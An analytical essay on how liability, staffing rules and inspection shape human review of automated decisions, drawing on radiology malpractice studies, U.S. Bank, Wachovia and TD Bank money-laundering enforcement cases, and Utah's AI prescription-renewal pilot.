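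A firm that fails the test may avoid hiring reviewers if it can rely on contract or consent, because it can then admit that its decisions are automated and provide a person only for those who ask. The number of reviewers it needs then depends on how many people ask. If Norwick could do this, and 2 per cent of the applicants behind its 160,000 weekly decisions asked for a ten-minute review, it would need about 13 full-time reviewers, compared with the 4.2 workers who fill its one post now. If only one in a thousand asked, a single reviewer would have time to spare. Norwick would therefore have a reason to make the request form hard to find.

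### How tight a limit "meaningful" sets

A standard of meaningful review, like the "necessary support" that the AI Act requires for overseers, implies a maximum volume equal to the reviewer's working time divided by the shortest review that a court or regulator would accept. But nobody has said how short that review can be. Judges have rejected reviews of a few seconds. The Virginia lawyer lost even with a minute or two per account, but he lost because of what he did with the time. None of these rulings sets a minimum time for a lawyer who asks the right questions.

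The effect of a minimum review time depends on how many cases each reviewer already handles. If courts required at least one minute per review, the Hanna lawyer could have gone on signing 1,300 suits a week with 18 hours left over, but Norwick would have to fill sixteen posts instead of one. With a five-minute minimum, the Hanna firm would have needed about three lawyers instead of one, and Norwick would need eighty posts.

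Enforcing the standard also depends on having records of how long reviews take. Bock won in the trial court because Pressler's own computers had logged the four seconds, and the public learned about Cigna's 1.2 seconds because someone let reporters see a spreadsheet. The Hanna order requires an electronic trace of each lawyer's visit to a file, which would let an investigator count the files a lawyer opened in a day, but it does not require the software to record when the lawyer closed them.

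## When liability holds volume down

A firm that pays for its overseers' missed errors has a reason to limit how many decisions each one reviews, even without a staffing law. If a missed error costs $10,000 and a minute of review costs $1, a manager who allows four seconds per decision is probably losing money. This incentive is the best argument against the prediction that fixed staffing leads to ever-rising volume.

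### How long a liable firm would review

Suppose the software gets a share p of its decisions wrong. The firm ends up paying for a share q of the errors that its overseers miss, at D dollars each. An overseer costs c dollars a minute, and on the detection curve used for Norwick an error survives t minutes of review with probability exp(−λt). Each decision then costs the firm

ct + pqD·exp(−λt)

The first term is the overseer's pay and the second is the damages the firm can expect. The firm does best to keep reviewing until a little more time costs as much as it saves, which happens when c = λpqD·exp(−λt). Solving for t gives the best review time:

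t* = (1/λ) ln(λpqD / c)

If λpqD is smaller than c, the formula gives a negative number. Even the first second of review then costs more than it saves, so the best review time is zero.

The table uses pay of $1 a minute, λ = 0.5, damages of $10,000 and an even chance that the firm has to pay.

| Software's error rate | Best review time | Reviews per eight-hour shift | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per 10,000 decisions |
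|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 minutes | 61 | 98% | 4 |
| 0.2% | 3.2 minutes | 149 | 80% | 4 |
| 0.05% | 27 seconds | 1,075 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.04% | None | No limit | 0% | 4 |
| 0.01% | None | No limit | 0% | 1 |

At a 2 per cent error rate, liability is far more demanding than Norwick's headcount rule. With one post and 160,000 decisions a week, Norwick would miss about 3,100 errors and owe some $15.5 million a week. It would do much better to fill 124 posts around the clock for $1.25 million a week and miss only 64 errors. It might also turn work away, because review and expected damages together now cost at least $9.82 per decision, and Norwick would lose money on any customer who pays less.

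As the last column shows, the people affected by the decisions are no safer when the error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The firm takes the whole improvement as shorter reviews, so each overseer covers 2.4 times as many decisions and four errors in every 10,000 decisions still get through. Missed errors start to fall only once the error rate drops below 0.04 per cent. By then the firm has stopped reviewing altogether, and the only oversight job left is the one the law requires.

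### When it is right to stop reviewing

It can be efficient for a firm to stop reviewing before it has caught every error. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) defines the best level of care as the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. By that test, spending $2 to prevent $1 of harm is wasteful, whoever pays. A firm that paid in full for every missed error would bear both costs, so it would stop reviewing at the efficient point. If each error in the example does $10,000 of harm, that point is an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

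Because Norwick pays for only half its missed errors, it stops reviewing when the error rate falls to 0.04 per cent. Between the two rates, nobody reviews, although review would be worth its cost. Above 0.04 per cent, Norwick does review, but always for 1.4 minutes too little. That shortfall is modest at a 2 per cent error rate, where the right time is 9.2 minutes, but at 0.2 per cent it is almost a third of the right time.

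For liability to hold volume down, the firm also has to know its error rate, which takes many slow checks. Shavell shows that when a party underestimates the risk, it takes even less care than weak liability alone would lead it to take. A firm with good software and few complaints could easily underestimate its risk.

Efficiency in this sense leaves jobs out of account, including those in the other 123 posts.

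### Errors that firms don't pay for

In Shavell's model, a party chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x)·q·min{h, y}

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, h the harm, y the party's assets and q the chance that someone sues. This has the same form as Norwick's cost per decision, with damages limited to what the firm owns. In the model, q may be low either because victims cannot trace the harm to its source or because the harm is so widely spread that nobody sues.

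Both apply to automated decisions. A job applicant whom Norwick's software wrongly rejects gets the same letter as one it rightly rejects. Applicants who suspect a mistake have to prove what caused it, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that opaque AI systems make causation harder to establish.

Small losses are seldom worth contesting. Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to appeal. If all of them won and Cigna only had to pay the original bill, wrongly denying a $350 test like Nick van Terheyden's would cost it $17.50 on average. Even if one denial in fifty were wrong, the average cost across all denials would be 35 cents. At $1 a minute for overseers, the formula gives a review time of zero, and doctors cost more than that.

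The next table keeps damages at $10,000 and changes only the share of missed errors that the firm pays for.

| Share of missed errors the firm pays for | Best review time at a 2% error rate | Best review time at a 0.2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.2 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 1 in 2 | 7.8 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 3.2 minutes | None |
| 1 in 200 | None | None |

Contracts can also reduce D. Norwick's customers are employers, and its standard terms might cap their claims at the fee they paid. If the fee is $10 per decision, a 2 per cent error rate exposes Norwick to an average liability of at most 20 cents per decision, too little to pay for any review. Rejected applicants never signed those terms and could still sue, for instance under discrimination law, but they are the least likely to know about the error.

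Recent European law does little for them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, including AI, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job offer. The European Commission proposed another directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused a loss, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Firms that can't pay, and their insurers

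A firm can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, so they may take too little care or enter a business that does more harm than good. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for any harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care at all.

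Software makes this worse because its errors can come in batches. Suppose a fault causes the software to wrongly reject 3,200 applicants before anyone finds it, and half of them eventually win $10,000 each. Norwick would owe $16 million. If the company is worth $2 million, that is the most it can lose, even if the fault runs for twice as long.

Negligence rules work better because a firm can escape liability completely by meeting the legal standard of care. In Shavell's model, some firms therefore take full care even though they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. But a firm must know what the standard is, and Norwick couldn't work out from the rulings on debt collection lawyers how many minutes it must spend on each applicant.

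Insurance brings in a party that can pay, and in principle an insurer could restore the lost incentive by charging careless firms more. If the insurer can see how much care a firm takes and sets the premium accordingly, a fully insured firm takes the right amount. If the insurer can't see it, a firm that the law forces to buy full cover takes no care, since care no longer affects what it pays. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $200 million in assets that has to buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. The company may economise on inspections and staff training if the insurer wouldn't notice, whereas without the policy its own $200 million would be at risk.

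Low-asset firms tend to buy too little liability insurance when it is voluntary. If a person with $30,000 bought a $100,000 policy, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Compulsory insurance solves this, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that it can shut out low-asset firms that ought to be in business.

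Insurers find it easier to check equipment than behaviour. Like an inspector, an insurer could easily confirm that Norwick has a supervisor on duty, but not that the supervisor reads anything. A premium based on headcount would give Norwick the same incentive to raise volume as the law does. But the software can record how long each decision stays on the screen. An insurer that demanded those records could charge more as the number of decisions per supervisor rose, which would work like a volume cap that the firm could pay to exceed.

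Some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Losing cover strengthens a rich firm's incentive to review carefully, but a firm with no assets to lose may hardly react.

### Why a headcount is a poor backstop

If liability is too weak, regulation can fill the gap. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four things to consider when choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run. Firms usually know their own business better than a regulator does, which favours liability. Large harms favour regulation because injurers may be unable to pay for them, and hidden or widely spread harms do so because victims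 may not sue.

The 1983 model shows how liability and regulation can work together. Its regulator can't see how much harm each firm might do, so it has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. If firms are also liable, the more dangerous ones have a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can lower it and burden the safe firms less. When firms hardly ever pay for their errors, liability gives them no reason to exceed the standard, and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

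That standard must set the amount of care, as a minimum review time would. Norwick's headcount rule sets only a wage bill, so it fails where the model relies on regulation most, when a growing firm seldom pays for its errors.

### When the overseer takes the blame

The formula treats the firm as one decision-maker, but the person who misses an error seldom sets the volume of work. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an accident in an automated system on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

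Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, and because that tank stayed full, they misjudged it. A clogged pipe had also been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the blame stopped with them.

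An overseer with 2,400 applications a day is in a similar position. If the overseer bears nine-tenths of the cost of a missed error, through damages, a lost licence or a lost career, the firm bears the equivalent of $1,000 per missed error instead of $10,000. At a 2 per cent error rate, the firm's optimal review time per application drops from 7.8 minutes to 3.2, although each missed error does the same harm.

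In theory, the overseer could demand higher pay for taking this risk, and the firm would again bear the full cost. That works only if overseers can judge the risk in advance and can pay the claims, and most couldn't cover many claims of $10,000. The law partly corrects this by making employers liable for their employees' negligence. Regulators can also penalize the people who set the workload, as they did when they fined a U.S. Bank executive.

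A licence might give an overseer the standing to refuse excessive work, but a duty to refuse does little when the employer pays for speed and nobody has said how much work is too much. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers must control their workload so that they can handle each matter competently, and in 2006 its ethics committee advised public defenders to decline new cases when they already had too many. A similar duty presumably applied to the Hanna lawyer, who still signed 1,300 suits a week. Norwick's supervisor, who holds no licence, couldn't even cite a professional rule to support a refusal.

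### Radiology as a test

Radiologists are a good test of whether liability restrains workload because they hold licences, patients sue them, and their output and mistakes leave records. About 37 per cent of American radiologists in a 2016 survey had faced at least one suit, according to *An Evolution of Reporting*. *Radiologist burnout* reports a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

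Radiologists' volume rose despite the lawsuits. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* found that on-call work, weighted for complexity, increased fourfold between 2006 and 2020. Part of the growth came from digital systems, which let radiologists get through images much faster, and part came from falling payments per scan, which encourage them to read more scans. Liability didn't hold volume steady, though it may have slowed the growth.

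A rough calculation suggests that the cost of malpractice claims alone gives hospitals little reason to slow radiologists down. *Malpractice in Radiology* cites a US rate of 14.83 claims for diagnostic error per 1,000 radiologist-years. Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 scans a year and a claim costs $500,000, including lawyers (both figures are invented). That comes to one claim per 670,000 scans, or about 74 cents a scan. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises missed findings by 25 per cent. Halving the rate would then cut missed findings by a fifth and save about 15 cents a scan in claims, far too little for a hospital to pay for twice the radiologist's time. Radiologists presumably read as carefully as they do because of professional pride, reputation, concern for patients, and a fear of being sued that may be out of proportion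 to the average cost of claims.

The 25 per cent estimate also implies a much smaller effect from hurrying than the detection curve does. On the curve, halving a 7.8-minute review raises missed errors sevenfold. If real reviewers' accuracy falls so little when they hurry, a liable firm will let them hurry more.

Other evidence does link volume to mistakes. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) found more errors on busier shifts at a large American academic hospital and argued for volume limits. In related work by the same group, higher shift volume went with 27 per cent higher odds of an error, and longer reading times with 18 per cent higher odds, according to AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*. The second link doesn't show that slow reading causes mistakes, because difficult scans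 probably take longer and go wrong more often. An insurer or court therefore can't judge a radiologist by reading time alone.

### Is fast reading negligent?

Some patients' lawyers have argued that radiologists were negligent because they read too fast. One argued that averaging half a second per image was careless, which led to a larger settlement. AuntMinnie's *Is it medical negligence to interpret an image quickly?* reports on a paper that disputes this argument on the grounds that all radiologists read this fast. The paper calculates that a radiologist has 0.86 seconds per image after subtracting 90 minutes a shift for interruptions, breaks and consultations. It concludes that reading a cross-sectional image in under a second is the current standard of care, so it can't be negligent. The figure is less alarming than it sounds because a CT scan can contain hundreds of these images, many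 of them nearly identical.

If negligence means falling below what colleagues do, the legal standard allows a faster pace whenever all of them speed up. A hospital would then risk a suit for working its radiologists harder than other hospitals do, but not for raising their workload every year along with the rest of the industry. American courts now look more to what a competent doctor would reasonably do than to custom, so they could still find a common pace too fast.

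Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers* describes the work of researchers who want courts to disregard daily volumes and average reading times and ask whether the miss itself fell below the standard of care. This would protect doctors from being called reckless for a pace their employer set, but it would also remove evidence that could lead a court to consider the employer's responsibility. Jurors are already inclined to look at the miss alone. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes hindsight bias: once an expert has pointed out a tumour on a scan, jurors can see it too and find it hard to believe that a trained doctor reasonably missed it.

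A radiologist who wants to refuse extra scans has no official US workload limit to cite. The American College of Radiology sets no minimum time per image, and Ivanovic and colleagues note that US radiology societies, unlike those in Europe and Japan, have no guidelines on managing workload to reduce errors.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

AI advice changes what jurors can hold against a doctor because it puts a second opinion on the record. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient was then harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they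 appoint themselves. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice scored higher than those who rejected it (5.45 versus 4.74 among Americans, and 6.03 versus 5.31 among German physicians). When the AI recommended something unusual, doctors scored about the same whether they accepted or rejected it. The experiment included only 248 German physicians, fewer than planned, and no participants heard arguments from lawyers or experts.

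Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes similar evidence from an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. AZmed, which sells radiology AI, reports the percentages in *Beyond the Algorithm*. In a case about a brain bleed, 72.9 per cent sided against the radiologist if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50.0 per cent if the AI had missed it too. For a lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. Participants were less harsh when told how often the AI was wrong.

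Taking more time over a scan can also reduce the risk of being found liable. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it twice. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should lower liability. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the team advises practices to weigh the lower liability against the efficiency they hope to gain from AI.

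Hospitals that compare the costs and savings may not choose the second reading. If it reduced the cost of every claim by the same proportion as it reduced the share of jurors who found fault, it would save about 22 cents a scan on the invented figures above. It would be better value if most future claims came from scans where the doctor had overruled the AI, because jurors are harshest in those cases. But if the first reading has to happen before the doctor sees the AI's result, the hospital must pay for that reading on every scan.

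The radiologist can get similar protection in a second or two by agreeing with the AI. Jurors are more lenient toward a radiologist who wrongly accepts the AI's "no bleed" than toward one who overrules a correct warning. This kind of liability gives a hurried radiologist a reason to take the AI's warnings seriously, but little reason to search scans the AI has marked clear.

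## Limiting what reaches the overseer, and what inspectors catch

Every scan still reaches a radiologist, however fast radiologists read. Banks can also hold staff steady by limiting how many cases reach their reviewers. Software scans the payments passing through a bank and raises an alert when something looks odd, and an investigator then looks into it. A bank that sets the software to raise fewer alerts can double its business without hiring more investigators, and its investigators can still spend an hour on each alert.

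Review time per alert can therefore stay the same for years while review time per payment falls towards zero. An inspector who sat beside the investigators would see them working carefully and thoroughly.

### One named officer and an adequate programme

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires US banks to watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. Each bank must name at least one person to run its compliance day to day. This headcount rule applies per bank, so a bank with 3,000 branches needs no more named officers than a bank with three branches.

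The bank must also run an adequate monitoring programme, with controls, training and independent testing that match its risks. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), which concerns U.S. Bank, says that appointing an officer is not enough if that person lacks the authority, resources or time to do the job. The Justice Department adds, in a statement of facts that U.S. Bank's parent company accepted, that a bank must assign enough staff for its volume of transactions. The law therefore accounts for volume only through an adequacy standard and does not specify how many transactions one investigator can cover. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, judge programmes case by case.

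### Wachovia's 300 alerts

According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010), Wachovia handled more than six million wire transfers a month for foreign banks and currency dealers. The bank routinely adjusted its software to suit the staff it had, keeping alerts about these customers at around 300 a month. The team that monitored them had as few as three people when the bank set it up in 2005.

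Each alert bundled 1,400 transactions on average, and some contained as many as 30,000. If three people had divided 300 alerts between them, they could have spent about an hour and a half on each alert, or about four seconds per transaction. A legal cap on alerts per investigator would have changed little, because Wachovia could have packed more transactions into each alert.

After the bank removed its limits in April 2009, the software at times raised more than 500 alerts about these customers' wire transfers. Wachovia also reviewed three years of business with 13 Mexican currency dealers and filed more than 4,200 reports on over $8 billion of suspicious transactions. It paid $160 million in penalties in 2010, without admitting or denying FinCEN's findings. The OCC (2010) attributed the poor monitoring of foreign customers mainly to "too much emphasis on staffing considerations" when the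 bank set its alerts.

### U.S. Bank's quota

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest American bank, was doing much the same thing and continued for another four years. It had installed monitoring software in 2004 and, on the vendor's advice, set the main tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month rather than an alert for every transaction above a certain level of risk. The quota fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown.

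It was reasonable for the bank to cut the quota so that investigators could move to a better tool. The main tool scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer, while a separate set of 22 rules, called Queries, was better at finding suspicious activity. But the bank also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts, and it picked only some of the wire-transfer alerts for investigation. In June 2013 its wire report flagged over 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

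For much of this time the bank had between 25 and 30 investigators. In 2012, with over $340 billion in assets, it had 32. It paid them less than the market rate, and competitors hired them away. FinCEN concluded that the bank kept its caps because they let it employ fewer people.

In a 2005 document, staff noted that the alert limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a "risk item". In December 2009 the officer in charge of the programme wrote to the chief compliance officer to compare the workload with 2007. He projected 47 per cent more suspicious activity reports, 123 per cent more inquiries from law enforcement and 160 per cent more closure recommendations, with 15.6 per cent more staff. He described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. He got no answer, so he wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank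 hired two investigators.

### Testing below the cut-off

The bank had a fair idea of what it was missing because, from at least 2007, investigators sampled activity that fell just short of triggering an alert and reviewed it as if it had triggered one. By October 2009, one such test had covered 47 items, and 17 had led to a suspicious activity report. (The officer's memo gave this as 26 per cent, but 17 out of 47 is 36 per cent.) In the year to November 2011, the rates for four of the Queries averaged between 30 and 80 per cent.

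These tests show what the unread alerts contain, which inspectors could not learn by watching the investigators. A rate near zero would have suggested that the cut-off was about right, but 80 per cent of the extra alerts deserved a report.

In April 2012 the bank stopped testing. The official minutes recorded the reason as the expectation that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this explanation admitted to a colleague that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed it. The bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it didn't have the staff to deal with.

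The OCC later made the bank reanalyse six months of transactions without the caps. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports on transactions worth $719 million, though the review also covered money transfers for non-customers that the bank had never monitored. About one alert in eleven led to a report, a much lower rate than the tests had found just below the old cut-off. Some cut-off is reasonable, because a smaller share of alerts leads to reports as investigators go further down the list. A report records only a suspicion, and many of these customers may have done nothing wrong, but the bank had been failing to file about 350 reports a month.

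### Nine years from warning to enforcement

The OCC's examiner repeatedly warned officials at U.S. Bank against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents that contained its monthly alert targets. But officials did not disclose that they had chosen the targets to suit their resources, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. Without that explanation, an examiner would have had trouble telling whether a quota of 500 reflected a careful judgement about risk or the number of staff available.

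The officer who had written the 2009 memo later told a colleague that the programme used "smoke and mirrors" to "pull the wool over the eyes" of the OCC. The chief compliance officer deleted the references to alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive. When the programme's new head ordered an end to the main quota, staff replaced it in February 2013 with a fixed risk-score threshold, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The threshold looked like the kind regulators wanted, but the monthly number of alerts stayed between 380 and 610.

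In February 2014, nine years after the first written warning, a new OCC examiner found evidence of the limits and began asking about them. The examiner had previously worked at U.S. Bank, and that experience presumably helped.

The bank paid $613 million in penalties in 2018. The Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* lists a $453 million forfeiture and penalties of $75 million for the OCC and $70 million for FinCEN. The Federal Reserve imposed the remaining $15 million. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring inadequate, and he had received memos warning about thin staffing.

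The enforcement brought more jobs. By 2018 U.S. Bank had increased its anti-money-laundering and related compliance staff by 156 per cent, to 540 people. Of these, 228 had duties that included investigating alerts, about seven times the 32 investigators it had in 2012. The two counts may not cover exactly the same work.

### TD Bank's "flat cost paradigm"

TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, left 92 per cent of its transactions between January 2018 and April 2024 out of its monitoring software, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024). The 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, included all domestic transfers through the main electronic clearing system and most cheques.

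Unmonitored transactions made up 74 per cent of the total value. The figures imply that they averaged about $1,250 each, compared with about $5,000 for monitored ones, so the bank tended to monitor larger payments. But it had not systematically checked since 2008 whether it was still safe to leave the rest unmonitored.

TD's senior executives held the bank to what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from year to year. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26 per cent. In their self-assessments, two of the executives responsible for the programme cited their ability to work within the flat budget. TD accepted this account in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* that accompanied its guilty plea.

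Between 2014 and 2022 the bank added no new monitoring rules and removed at least nine. In 2011 it had switched off a rule for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to improve and restore it, but left it off for eleven years. In that time a laundering network paid $122 million in cash into one account. The old rule would have raised about 161 alerts on the account, but without it the software raised none.

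TD's monitoring of Zelle, a payment app, shows that a control can be in place and still flag almost nothing. The bank added Zelle payments to two existing rules, which flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Zelle limited those customers to $10,000 in any 30 days, which made the rules practically impossible to trigger. In 2021 executives told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

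Even the alerts that TD did raise were too many for its staff. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a backlog of over 70,000 alerts in 2018. In 2019 the global head of the programme responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". TD cleared the backlog in 2020 with more staff and overtime. TD neither admits nor denies the parts of the order that go beyond its plea.

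As investigators worked through the alerts, they referred more customers to the team that closed accounts. For a long time, only one employee on that team reviewed the thousands of requests that arrived each year. Between 2018 and 2021, customers the bank had decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through their accounts while the closures were pending. Hiring more people at one stage of a review can move the backlog to the next stage.

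A backlog is easier to see than payments that never enter the software, because those payments don't form a queue. For years, TD's directors saw reports that marked the alert queue as "red", though they were slow to act on them.

TD's executives also knew what had happened to U.S. Bank. After that bank's 2018 settlement, one of them assured an oversight committee that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, tested for suspicious activity below each of its thresholds. But TD had effectively stopped this testing by the start of 2018, citing competing priorities and limited resources. From 2018 to 2022 it tested one of its roughly 40 rules.

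In October 2024 TD became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that it agreed to pay $1.8 billion in that case and about $3.1 billion in all. TD Bank Group (2024) told investors that the settlement also required an outside monitor, made the bank prioritize funding and staffing for its remediation work, and barred its US banks from growing beyond $434 billion in assets. The asset limit also restrains the amount of business that the staff have to cover.

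TD's staffing had varied with the pressure on the bank. The programme had fewer people in 2022 than in 2020, while alerts kept rising. With investigations under way, the bank nearly doubled the programme's staff in the six months to May 2024, according to FinCEN.

TD spent $507 million on repairing its US anti-money-laundering program in the 2025 financial year and expected to spend a similar amount in 2026, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*. American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD* reports that the bank expected these costs to moderate in the second half of 2026 and that the asset limit was still in force. TD is also using AI heavily in the repairs, according to PYMNTS's *TD Bank Scales AI to Fix AML Program* (2026). Some of the new jobs may therefore not last, though the bank could also use the software to monitor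 more payments.

### When understaffing pays

Suppose a bank saves S dollars a year by understaffing its monitoring, and does so for T years. If the chance that regulators eventually catch it is p and the penalty is F, understaffing pays on average when

S × T > p × F

The break-even chance of detection is S × T / F. If the bank thinks its chance of getting caught is lower than that, it expects to come out ahead.

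U.S. Bank eventually had 196 more people working on alerts than in 2012. Using an invented cost of $100,000 per person per year, it had been saving about $20 million a year. FinCEN says the bank kept the caps for at least five years. For TD, the table uses an assumed saving of $100 million a year over the ten years covered by its plea. That annual saving is about a fifth of what TD now spends on repairs.

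| Bank and penalty | Total saved | Penalty | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank, if it expected Wachovia's penalty | $100 million | $160 million | 63% |
| U.S. Bank, with the penalty it paid | $100 million | $613 million | 16% |
| TD, if it expected U.S. Bank's penalty | $1 billion | $613 million | Pays even if detection is certain |
| TD, with the penalty it paid | $1 billion | $3.1 billion | 32% |

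On these figures, the penalties known when each bank made its decisions were a weak deterrent. TD had even less reason to worry if it judged by its own experience, since regulators had fined it only $37.5 million for monitoring failures in 2013. Delay also helps the bank, because it gets the savings years before it pays the penalty. If money is worth 7 per cent a year to TD and the penalty comes at the end of the tenth year, its break-even chance rises from 32 to about 45 per cent.

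Catching a bank sooner works as well as fining it more. If examiners had stopped U.S. Bank after one year, the same penalty would have lowered the break-even chance from 16 to about 3 per cent. After five years, the same result would have required a penalty of about $3 billion.

The comparison probably makes understaffing look somewhat more attractive than it was, because it leaves out the growth that TD gave up under the asset limit and the cost of hurried repairs. But the penalties also punished other offences, such as U.S. Bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending business, so the part that punished understaffing was smaller than the figure used in the table. The people who decide on staffing also have different incentives from the bank. A manager gets credit for a flat budget every year, while shareholders pay most of the fine long afterwards. LaFontaine's $450,000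 penalty was meant to address that gap, but it was less than 0.1 per cent of what the bank paid.

### Utah lets doctors check fewer cases

A regulator can also allow a firm to send fewer cases to people, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions. In a state pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a doctor must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which about 10 per cent go to a random safety review. (Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000.)

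Utah's medical board worried that the AI would authorise prescription renewals without enough clinical oversight. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied in April that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

Because the later sample is a percentage, it grows with the number of renewals. Suppose doctors do the safety reviews and spend five minutes on each. At 10 per cent, the reviews take about eight hours a week if the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a week, and 833 hours, or the work of 21 full-time doctors, if it renews 100,000. If the state instead required a fixed sample of 50 a week, the reviews would take about four hours at either volume.

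Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal. If a doctor costs $2 a minute and takes five minutes, reviewing every renewal would cost $10 each, and the company would lose money on each one. Reviewing a tenth would cost an average of $1 per renewal. The business therefore depends on reaching the later phase, and the company would have a reason to ask for a smaller sample after that.

The right sample size depends on the sample's purpose. Fifty random checks a week add up to 2,600 a year. If 2 per cent of prescriptions are wrong, a doctor who spots every error in the sample will find about 52, enough to estimate the error rate to within about half a percentage point. This holds whether the service writes 50,000 prescriptions a year or 5 million. A regulator can therefore use a fixed sample to check whether the AI is still safe, but the sample can't protect most of the patients who receive a wrong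 prescription. At 100,000 prescriptions a week, the AI would make 2,000 errors and the doctor would see about one of them.

Utah's random checks can select any prescription, including those that the AI handled with no sign of trouble, so unlike U.S. Bank's alerts, they also test cases below the cut-off. U.S. Bank could quietly cancel its tests when the results became inconvenient, but a company in a pilot like Utah's would have to break the terms of its permission to do the same.

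### What inspectors could measure

An inspector of AI oversight could start by checking how long reviewers spend on each item, which software can log automatically. Bank regulators already look at similar figures. Compliance Services Group describes an $8 million penalty against a Texas bank where analysts reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day, which left less than five minutes for each alert in an eight-hour day.

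The same measure would have made U.S. Bank look good. Its main tool produced 500 alerts a month for 30 investigators, or about 17 each, which is less than one per working day, though they also had Query alerts to review. To catch a firm that narrows what it sends to people, an inspector has to divide the reviewers' time by everything the software handles, not just the cases they open. Norwick could still inflate that figure by disabling the "next" button for sixty seconds on every application, even if its supervisor spent the time looking at a phone.

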